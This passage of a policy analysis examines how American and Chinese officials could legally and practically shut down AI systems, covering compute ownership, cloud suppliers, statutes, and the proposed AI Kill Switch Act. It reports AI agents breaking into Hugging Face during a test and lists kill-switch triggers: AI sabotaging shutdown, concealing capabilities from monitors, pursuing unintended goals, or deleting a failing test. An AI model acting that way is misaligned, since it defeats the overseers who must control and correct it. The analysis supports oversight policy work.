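If Anthropic cooperated, officials would need four companies rather than all twelve. Anthropic's engineers could end its training runs and close its own service, and the three big clouds could withdraw the model from theirs. If Anthropic refused, or if an intruder had taken over its systems, each of the six suppliers would have to find and end Anthropic's work. Officials would need the landlords only if a supplier also failed to act. A particular model may not run at every supplier, but officials would have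 to ask all six to be sure.

Clouds also rent from each other, which further complicates OpenAI's arrangements. When Microsoft could not supply OpenAI quickly enough, it leased capacity from CoreWeave and Lambda, another specialist firm, according to TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race*. In early 2026, 45 percent of CoreWeave's revenue came from a single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, and another 20 percent almost certainly came from OpenAI. If CoreWeave were ordered to stop OpenAI's work, its staff could find the machines that OpenAI rents directly, but they might not recognize OpenAI's work on machines rented in Microsoft's name. The order would therefore have to go to Microsoft too.

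### Few owners, many customers

This structure makes the owners easy to reach. Two calls, to Google and Microsoft, would reach the owners of about 42 percent of the world's AI computing, and seven calls would reach the owners of 78 percent. An American official would not have to deal with a separate computing company in each city, as a Chinese official might.

But with so few owners, a single refusal matters a lot. If Google's lawyers spent two days challenging an order to shut down all advanced AI computing, a quarter of the world's supply could keep running in the meantime, compared with about 4 percent if CoreWeave did the same.

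Stopping the right work is also much harder than reaching the right company. Each big cloud has thousands of customers with no connection to the emergency. About half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, and much of the rest supports Google's own products, such as search, maps and translation. Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. An order to switch off every AI chip at these companies would be simple to write, but it would interrupt services that millions of people use. Officials would almost certainly prefer a narrower order, and someone would then have to identify which jobs to stop. Heim and colleagues thought cloud providers could cut off a named customer, but that helps only if the account is in that customer's name.

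At giant campuses such as New Carlisle and Colossus 1, one developer uses all or nearly all of the machines, so an operator could shut down the whole site and affect few outsiders. The largest training runs need that kind of site, so they may be easier to stop without disrupting others than a model that serves customers from shared data centers around the country.

### Private power and government machines

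Some data centers generate their own electricity, usually because the local grid cannot connect them soon enough. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its lifetime. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the normal price for power to open a year sooner.

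If a data center can run without the grid, officials cannot bypass an uncooperative operator by having the electricity company disconnect the line. They would have to go to the operator, whoever runs the generators, or the fuel supplier if the generators burn gas. Their list of data centers would need to show where the power comes from as well as who owns the chips.

The federal government probably has few AI machines of its own to switch off. Epoch AI's *FAQ* doesn't give a separate share for the US national laboratories. It includes them in an "everyone else" group that has about 17 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That group also includes dozens of smaller cloud firms, foreign projects and Tesla, which alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the laboratories, contractors employ most of the staff who run the machines.

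The government is also a customer, and its contracts give it some control. Federal contracts commonly let an agency cancel them or pause the work they cover. An agency could use such a clause to halt a model that a contractor runs on its behalf, or it could stop using the model. The clause would not cover the same model when the contractor runs it for a bank or a university, and it would not normally give officials the passwords to the contractor's systems. The threat of losing a large contract might persuade a company to do more than the contract requires, but the company can refuse and give up the money. Officials need a law to compel a company to stop work for its other customers.

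### Is American computing more concentrated than China's?

The two countries' totals are easier to compare than their owners. China's official figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing. That equals about 800,000 H100 chips at the speed Epoch AI uses for an H100, or 1.6 million if Chinese officials were counting a more precise kind of calculation, which the chip does half as fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5 percent of the world total, which falls between those two numbers. Smuggled chips could add between 300,000 and 1.6 million. China's companies together may therefore own about as much computing as Oracle, or about as much as Amazon if the highest smuggling estimate is right.

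The most useful measure for a shutdown is the share of computing that the five largest owners hold in each country. In the United States, they hold an estimated 75 to 91 percent. No equivalent figure exists for China because the same estimates group all Chinese buyers together, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that this group does not represent government ownership.

The available evidence suggests that China's five largest owners of AI computing hold a smaller share than their American counterparts, because the three state telecom operators, four large technology companies and dozens of cities all appear to have or be building it. To match even the low American figure, China's top five would have to hold three-quarters of the total, leaving a quarter for the other two large organizations, all the cities and everyone else. They could hold that much, because many of the cities' computing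 centers are small and a few companies may have bought most of the best chips.

Measured by company, private American computing is therefore probably more concentrated than China's state-coordinated computing. The evidence for concentration in the United States is fairly strong. The correction of April 2026 changed the world total by about 5 percent, and an error several times as large would still leave five companies with most American-owned computing. The evidence for the comparison with China is much weaker, and a reliable count of chips by owner in China could reverse the conclusion.

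The answer also changes if the Chinese state counts as one owner. The three telecom operators have separate managers, staff and control systems, but the central government controls all three. Combining them with city-owned companies would raise China's concentration of ownership, perhaps above the American level. Combining them makes sense for the legal order, since one government can instruct them all as their owner, but less sense for the shutdown, because each operator's staff must still find and stop the work on their own machines.

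American-owned AI computing is also concentrated in a few companies more than in a few sites. New Carlisle, one of the largest AI sites in the world, had only about 3 percent of it at the end of 2025. The government could reach the owners of most of this computing with five calls, but those owners would have to stop work at many sites.

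## Legal texts: what American officials may order

No federal statute gives an American official a general power to shut down an AI system. The closest laws deal with other problems, such as keeping weapons technology from rivals or preventing blackouts, so government lawyers would have to argue that one of them covers a dangerous model.

| Law | Who may act | Condition | What it directly reaches |
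|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy reason to control the technology | Supply to foreign persons |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | President | A declared emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | President, usually through an agency | A judgment that the order promotes national defense | Civilian work that stands in the way of defense work |
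| Communications Act, section 706 | President | A proclaimed war or threat of war (for radio, any national emergency) | Communication lines and stations |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Department | An emergency in the electricity supply | Power companies |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | The state's grid operator, through local utilities | A shortage that forces power cuts | Large new electricity users |

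### Powers over foreign dealings

Export law allows fast action because the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a certain product now needs a license, without publishing a rule first. Nvidia received such a letter about its best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before the general restrictions on selling them to China came out. In June 2026 the department used export law against two Anthropic models.

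But the law only controls what foreign persons receive. This includes foreign persons in the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to that engineer's country. A company could comply by blocking foreigners while it keeps serving Americans and has staff who are citizens or permanent residents train the model. If the company can't tell which users are foreign, it might have to block everyone.

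A company could also argue that its users receive no technology. The Commerce Department has long treated remote use of another firm's computers as a service, and someone who types questions into a chatbot never receives the model's weights. Export rules also generally exempt software that its developer has published, so they do not cover most open-weight models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act goes further. Once the president has declared an emergency, he may forbid the use of property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest". The law would suit a case in which foreign hackers had stolen a model and were running it on rented American chips, since the threat would be foreign and the president could forbid every American company to deal with the hackers. If a model escaped its developer's control in Indiana, the law would fit badly, because government lawyers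 would still need a foreign source for the threat even if they could point to foreign shareholders, such as the Japanese company SoftBank at OpenAI.

Congress also barred presidents from using this law to block "informational materials" or personal communications, and a company could argue that a chatbot's answers are both. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs. The ruling invalidates an example in Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, an online reference page that cites the 2025 tariffs as a sign that courts let presidents read the law broadly.

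### Powers over industry, networks and electricity

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies fill defense orders ahead of civilian ones, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Longterm Wiki notes that he could direct Microsoft, Amazon or Meta to run government AI work on particular chips before serving their customers. Such an order would displace a civilian training run on those chips, so officials could in theory use one to stop a run. A court might well find the order a pretext if the government had no real need for the computing.

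Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase production of goods, such as ventilators and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act originally also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining provisions are also temporary, so officials would have to check that Congress had renewed the ones they wanted to use.

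Section 706 comes closer than anything else in current law to letting the president shut off the internet. Congress extended it to wired networks in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he may close any facility for wire communication. He could use this power to cut a data center's outside lines, which would stop an AI agent from attacking other systems through them. A training run inside might continue, however, and lawyers would argue about whether the data center itself is a communication facility. It would also be hard to describe an AI accident as a threat of war if no foreign enemy was behind it.

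In an electricity emergency, the Energy Department may give orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act "with or without notice, hearing, or report", which makes it one of the quickest powers on paper. In May 2025 the department used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its closing date. The section covers connecting, generating and delivering power but does not mention disconnecting a customer. If electricity were short, the department could perhaps order a utility to send a data center's supply elsewhere. A newer section of the same act, 215A, covers cyberattacks on the grid. It would fit a case in which an AI system was attacking power stations, but any order would have to protect or restore the grid and would expire after 15 days unless the department renewed it.

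Texas has the only law in the table that plainly provides for cutting off data centers. Under Senate Bill 6, sites that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect to the grid after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility reduce their power when the grid operator orders forced cuts. If chips there used as much power as CoreWeave's, 75 megawatts would run about 70,000 H100-equivalents, enough for many large training runs. But the grid operator can order these cuts only during a power shortage, so it could not use the law to stop a dangerous model when electricity is plentiful. The law also leaves out sites connected earlier, which probably include at least part of Oracle's campus in Abilene. A data center with its own generators could keep running after the utility cut it off.

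Texas nonetheless requires the equipment to be in place before an emergency, which the federal laws do not. Even if a federal official found a suitable statute, the company might have no quick way to obey an order under it.

### What a court could do, and how soon

If no statute applied, the president might claim that the Constitution lets him act alone. Harry Truman tried this on April 8, 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no such power.

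Courts still follow a concurring opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action, weakest when he acted against its wishes, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses in labor disputes and had decided against it, which counted heavily against Truman. Halting a computation for a few days is a smaller step than taking over a steel mill, and judges might tolerate it if lives were at risk. But an AI company's lawyers could point to the shutdown bills that Congress has not passed. A bill that never leaves committee is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the 1947 decision, though it would not help the president.

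The steel case also shows that an unlawful order can last for weeks. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 29, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled for the owners on June 2, nearly eight weeks after the seizure.

Courts moved faster in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to ban two Chinese-owned apps under its emergency economic powers. On September 18, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on the messaging app WeChat that would start on September 20. A judge in California blocked them before they took effect because the users who sued had raised serious free-speech questions. On September 27, a judge in Washington blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads a few hours before it was due to begin, largely because the emergency powers law exempts informational materials and personal communications.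 The plaintiffs in both cases had time to prepare because the president had signed the underlying orders in August. If an order came without warning, the company's lawyers would not have that time, and the machines might already be off when they reached a judge.

A company can also challenge an agency's order as arbitrary or as beyond the powers Congress gave the agency, and a judge can suspend the order while the case proceeds. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear law, so agencies have more trouble applying old statutes to new problems. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of review, which gives officials another reason to use export law even when it fits poorly. The company could still bring constitutional claims against those decisions.

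Free speech is the constitutional claim most likely to stop a shutdown early. American courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, but they have barely begun to decide whether a model's output is protected speech, and if so, whose speech it is. A shutdown order would be easier to defend if the model had attacked hospitals than if the order were based on the content of its answers to voters. Property claims would probably come too late to stop a shutdown. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, so an owner who wins normally gets money afterwards.

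The Constitution does not always require a hearing before an emergency order. In 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine at once if it put the public in imminent danger, with a hearing to follow. Officials have no similar statute written for AI emergencies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917 would give American officials the power to order AI systems shut down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure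 Security Agency, which can already give emergency orders to federal civilian agencies but not to private firms.

The text before the US House of Representatives covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, using the 16,000 H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3 would cost $100 million after about 104 days.

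Read literally, the revenue test excludes the newest models. A model that went on sale in September 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill could not apply to it until January 2027, however much revenue its developer had. The department might avoid this by reading "technology" as a whole product line or by changing the definitions, which it would have to revise within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

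The secretary could give an order after determining that one of four things had occurred:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
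- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last item sets no minimum harm, and many AI systems pursue unintended goals in small ways. A coding agent that deleted a failing test when told to fix the program might qualify. But the bill would apply only after an incident had happened. If officials learned that a model was about to help someone attack a power grid, they could not use the bill unless the model had already met one of the four triggers. The sponsors say the bill deals with the problem behind the Anthropic order, which they describe as models with very advanced hacking abilities, but the ability to hack is not one of the triggers.

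The secretary's order must be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the department would also consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving important work to an earlier version, and would weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The bill does not mention training runs. An order to "shut down" a system might cover further training of a model already on sale, but a new model in training has no customers or revenue. The bill also does not provide for orders to landlords or to companies that only supply machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might count as covered companies for Anthropic's models because they sell access to them, but CoreWeave and Fluidstack probably would not. If Anthropic refused to obey, the secretary would have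 no clear power to order those two suppliers to act instead.

The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. Its only language about speed is "as soon as practicable", which applies to three duties that follow an order: preserving the weights and records, notifying users, and confirming to the secretary that the company has carried out the order. The secretary could presumably write a deadline into the order, and a company that must confirm quickly has to act quickly. But a company could also argue that an orderly shutdown of a system used by hospitals takes days.

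A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill rules out an automatic pause only while the secretary reconsiders and does not forbid the court to suspend the order, so a judge might do so within days or even hours.

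Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Anthropic pays SpaceX about twice the higher fine each day for computing. The department could impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so in the first hours the threat of a fine matters more than the fine itself. The attorney general could also ask a court to force compliance, which might be quicker.

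One clause could weaken the bill considerably. A violation that results from a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within a month.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

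The department could answer that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such definition, and that the models were pursuing the goal it gave them, since it had prompted them to look for ways to break into systems. Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute, offers OpenAI some support. He told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the system was "directed to do something, and then did it". The department seems to have the better argument about where the test ended, since a controlled environment is meant to contain the system. OpenAI has the better argument about the goal, although no one there appears to have intended an attack on Hugging Face.

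The department would find the unreleased model harder to restrict. It had no outside customers or revenue, so OpenAI would not be a covered company with respect to it. Lieu's office names the escaped model as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, describes an unreleased one. Both may be right, because Politico reported that the incident involved two of OpenAI's most advanced models (*House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026, reposted by Lieu's office). In that case, the department might have been able to restrict the model that customers used, but not the one OpenAI was still testing. If the released model had gone on sale only in 2026, the revenue test might have excluded it too.

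Congress could close much of this gap by extending the bill to tests that affect outside systems and by dropping the revenue requirement for companies that already sell a large model. Even with these changes, the bill would have been little use during the breach, because for days nobody knew which company to send the order to.

### Company switches and state switches

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. A News reports that the company, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. This could be the fastest arrangement when the company notices the danger and wants to stop, because its engineers could act without waiting for a legal order. But it would not force a company to shut down its model if the company disagreed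 with the government or feared losing customers to a rival that stayed online.

In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended giving California officials the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days under the House bill.

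California could act earlier than the federal government could under H.R. 9917, because its officials would not have to wait for an incident. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency) reports that the order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

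Many of the machines are in other states, such as Indiana, Texas and Tennessee, but California may still be able to have them stopped through OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco and whose engineers can stop jobs remotely. California would have more trouble with a developer or cloud provider based elsewhere. Companies could also argue that one state cannot regulate computing across the country, or that federal law overrides the state's. The plan is still only a recommendation, and the legislature would have to grant California officials this power.

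### Objections to a switch

Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul said the requirement was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only delay action. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy had already conceded that the bill was imperfect but thought Congress would otherwise never deal with the issue.

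Paul's point about breadth applies less to H.R. 9917, because the bill's thresholds exclude most medical software. A hospital program built on a covered model could still stop working if that model were shut down, which is presumably why the bill mentions backup systems and earlier versions.

Thierer objects to the government's role. He told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack, which supports his point about speed. The delay is a weaker argument against having the power at all, since some emergencies will last longer than four days and the responsible company will sometimes be obvious from the start.

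He warned that a mandatory switch over any information or communications system would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. According to Reason, Congress abandoned an "internet kill switch" proposal in 2010 partly because of similar fears about speech. Lieu and Moran's bill includes some protections, such as court review and a report to Congress after each order. But the secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, and the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" is vague enough that an official could use it against a company the administration dislikes. A narrower definition that required a minimum level of harm or danger would address much of this objection.

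Officials can also pressure companies without a new law. President Donald Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that his administration had once warned an AI executive to "get ready to go to jail" over something bad the person was reportedly doing with AI, and that the executive then "totally changed everything". Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns* gives no name or date, so the story is hard to check. If it is true, a threat from the White House can work faster than any statute. It could also be harder to challenge than a formal power with written findings, because there is no written order for a judge to review.

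Thierer also expects companies to meet a government standard and do no more, which would create a "false baseline of safety". He notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so strict rules could put American developers at a disadvantage. Reason compares the bill to the years of approvals that held back American drone companies while China came to dominate the market. That comparison fits a licensing system better than an emergency power, because H.R. 9917 would not require permission to release a model.

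The sponsors say they are not slowing AI down. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that people must keep the ability to control what they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argued that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that others can't. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, though he offered no evidence.

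*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates preferred mandatory monitoring and said AI systems were not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Monitoring would help detect problems sooner, but it would not give officials authority over a company that ignored the warning.

### The bills and the president, December 2026

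None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, because otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Kennedy's bill had not advanced since Paul's objection. California's legislators could propose new bills from December 7.

Congress was also considering measures that could help or hinder a state switch. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Two more drastic bills would ban training advanced models nationwide until a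 new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. These are the only proposals here that clearly cover training runs, but they would stop them through a general pause, not an emergency order.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. If every member voted and all Democrats voted together, they would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Lieu's bill has a Republican co-sponsor, but no vote has yet shown how many other Republicans would support it.

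Trump's position has shifted. In September he said that the country already had the guardrails it needed to regulate and prosecute AI companies (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*) and that he was himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also said "we always have something to stop them", which *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) took as a hint at a kill switch. On *60 Minutes* he was more open, saying that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety and didn't mind guardrails as long as the United States kept its lead.

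In the same interview he said that China's only guardrail was that "whatever President Xi says goes", and described his own authority as "pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong".

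## Legal texts: what Chinese officials may order

A large body of Chinese emergency law gives officials far below President Xi powers of their own, which Trump's phrase "whatever President Xi says goes" leaves out. Legislators wrote most of these powers with explosions, epidemics, hacking and war in mind, but several are broad enough to cover a dangerous AI system.

| Law | Who may act | Condition | What it directly reaches |
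|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Governments from county level up; the State Council in the gravest cases | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | Data centers and equipment, and sometimes their electricity |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Cyberspace, telecom and police authorities; the State Council for regional network restrictions | A network security incident, or a significant risk of one | Networks and whoever runs them, including data centers |
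| Data Security Law (2021) | The regulator of the industry concerned, the police and security agencies | A data security incident, or data processing that may threaten national security | Data storage and processing, probably including training |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (2010) | The national legislature's standing committee, then the State Council and the Central Military Commission | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Information networks, energy supply and requisitioned property |
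| Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators | A breach of the rules | Models offered to the public |

### Closing a site under emergency law

The Emergency Response Law comes closest to a general shutdown power. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) prints the version in force since November 2024 beside two earlier drafts. Under Article 73, the government handling an accident may ban or restrict the use of equipment, close a site, and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. Officials could use this power on a server hall whether a state telecom, a city or ByteDance owned it. They could restrict only certain machines, which would stop one training run and leave the rest of the building working. Article 10 requires them to match their measures to the danger and to prefer those that best protect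 people's and companies' rights.

The law covers a sudden event that "may" cause serious harm, so officials could act against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone. They have less power when an accident is likely but has not happened. During the two highest levels of warning, they may close places that the expected emergency could damage. That power applies more naturally to a threatened hospital than to the data center causing the threat. To act against the data center, officials would probably have to use their general authority to make companies take precautions against known hazards.

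The government of the county where an emergency happens must act at once and report upward, skipping a level if necessary. If it can't contain the harm, a higher government takes over. The State Council, China's cabinet, is responsible for an emergency that affects two provinces. It would therefore be responsible, at least formally, if a model running in Inner Mongolia attacked hospitals in Guangdong.

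A company's duty to obey is a little less clear when its data center is in Inner Mongolia and the emergency is in Guangdong. Article 78 applies to organizations in the place where the emergency happens, and the company's lawyers could say that place was Guangdong. This argument would do little to help them, because Inner Mongolia's government could declare its own emergency where the data center is. Officials may also demand information they need for the response, so they could ask an operator which customer was using which machines.

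### Accident or attack

Officials' options depend on how they classify the emergency. In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025). The plan classes network, data and information security incidents as accidents, along with mining disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For accidents, Article 73 lets officials close sites and restrict equipment.

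Article 74 goes further, allowing officials to control the supply of electricity, fuel and water in a specified area. It applies to "social security incidents" such as crime, terrorism and unrest. If an AI system escaped because of a programming error, that would probably count as an accident, and officials could not use Article 74 to cut the system's power. They could use it if criminals had set the same system to attack banks. The plan says that emergencies often overlap, so government lawyers would have some room to argue that one event was both an accident and a social security incident.

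Chinese officials might also be able to cut off electricity under the Work Safety Law. If a business with a serious hazard refuses an order to stop work and an accident is a real danger, a safety regulator can tell the electricity supplier to disconnect it. The regulator's head must approve this, and the business gets 24 hours' notice except in an emergency. Lawmakers had factories and mines in mind, so a regulator could fairly easily use the law if an AI system were interfering with a chemical plant, but would have to stretch it to cover a model that was stealing passwords.

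If ordinary measures fail, Chinese authorities can declare a state of emergency. Under the Constitution, the standing committee of the national legislature decides whether to declare one for the whole country or an entire province, and the State Council decides for parts of a province. Any extraordinary measures would then have to follow existing laws or separate rules from the standing committee. Officials would probably not need a state of emergency to close one data center.

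### Networks, data and war

The Cybersecurity Law is aimed at network operators, which it defines as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Under the law, a network includes computers that store or process information. A cloud company, a data center operator and a model developer would normally all qualify as network operators, but a landlord who owned only the building probably would not.

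*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET, gives the amended text. After a security incident, Article 57 lets officials require operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to keep the harm from spreading. That wording could cover ending a job, closing an account or disconnecting a server. But the article does not name the agency that gives the instruction. Under Article 9, the cyberspace authorities are in charge of coordination and share supervision with the telecom regulator, the police and others, each within its own duties.

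Article 60 allows the State Council to impose or approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a specified area to protect national security or public order, or to deal with a major social security incident. Officials could use such restrictions to stop AI agents in one region from reaching targets elsewhere. The restrictions would also cut off other people and businesses in the region, and might not stop a training run.

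The Cybersecurity Law amendments that took effect in January 2026 added little to these powers. According to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they left operators' duties unchanged, specified the penalties and extended enforcement against activities abroad. A new article on AI provides for state support for research and computing infrastructure, and for closer risk monitoring and security supervision, but it gives officials no power to stop a model. The top fine for failing in basic security duties is 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. Tencent's capital spending in early 2026 exceeded that every hour, so a company has more reason to fear losing its license or the government's goodwill.

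The Data Security Law requires the responsible regulator to start its emergency plan and act to contain the harm when a data security incident occurs. Because the law counts any electronic record of information as data, it probably covers model weights as well as training text. Officials could use it if someone had stolen a model or was training one on secret records, but it would be less suited to a model that behaved harmfully but whose training data was legal.

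The National Defense Mobilization Law gives the government its widest control over industry, but only in a grave national crisis. After the standing committee decides to mobilize, the government can place information networks and energy supply under special control and requisition private property. If the threat is direct and immediate, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can start mobilizing without waiting for that decision, reporting to the standing committee at the same time. A cyberattack by a hostile country might justify mobilization, but a faulty chatbot would not.

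### Public AI services and their registration

China also has rules specifically for AI. In 2023, seven central agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued interim measures on generative AI services. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must restrict or end that user's service. Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

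These measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they do not cover most training runs or a developer's internal tests. An official who wanted to stop either would have to rely on the emergency, network or data laws.

Registration could save time even when the measures don't apply. Before launch, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must complete a safety assessment and register its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities. Officials therefore know which company is responsible for a public chatbot and have dealt with its staff before. They are much less likely to learn from the registration which data centers are running the model on a given day, and registration gives them no technical control over the model.

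### What the plans for AI contain

Chinese authorities are extending their general emergency system to advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 research paper. The system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper found that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still being developed. It suggested borrowing from the safety policies of leading foreign AI developers, which test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance what to do at each level of risk. Under such a policy, officials would have less to argue about in an emergency because they would already have agreed when a model should stop.

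The national plan doesn't list AI accidents separately. An official could treat one as a network security incident, which would give it a level and a chain of command under the plan. But that classification doesn't determine whether the official should end a training run, block users or cut the power.

One principle of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is that humans should keep ultimate control of AI systems, which would be hard to do without some way of stopping them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, attribute the framework to China's most influential AI standards body and read it as a sign of growing concern about people losing control of AI. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the government drafted it with research organizations and leading companies and released it on September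 15, 2025.

The framework is guidance, so a company without an off switch does not break the law merely by ignoring the framework, although regulators could later turn its recommendations into mandatory standards. The national emergency plan binds the officials who have to carry it out. Companies' enforceable duties come mainly from the laws and the 2023 measures, and from orders officials give under them.

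China still had no general AI law in 2025. The State Council had included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. It is unclear whether a new draft or a dedicated emergency plan for AI followed in 2026. The government may also have an unpublished emergency plan, since it keeps some of its security planning secret.

### Summonses, Party instructions and appointments

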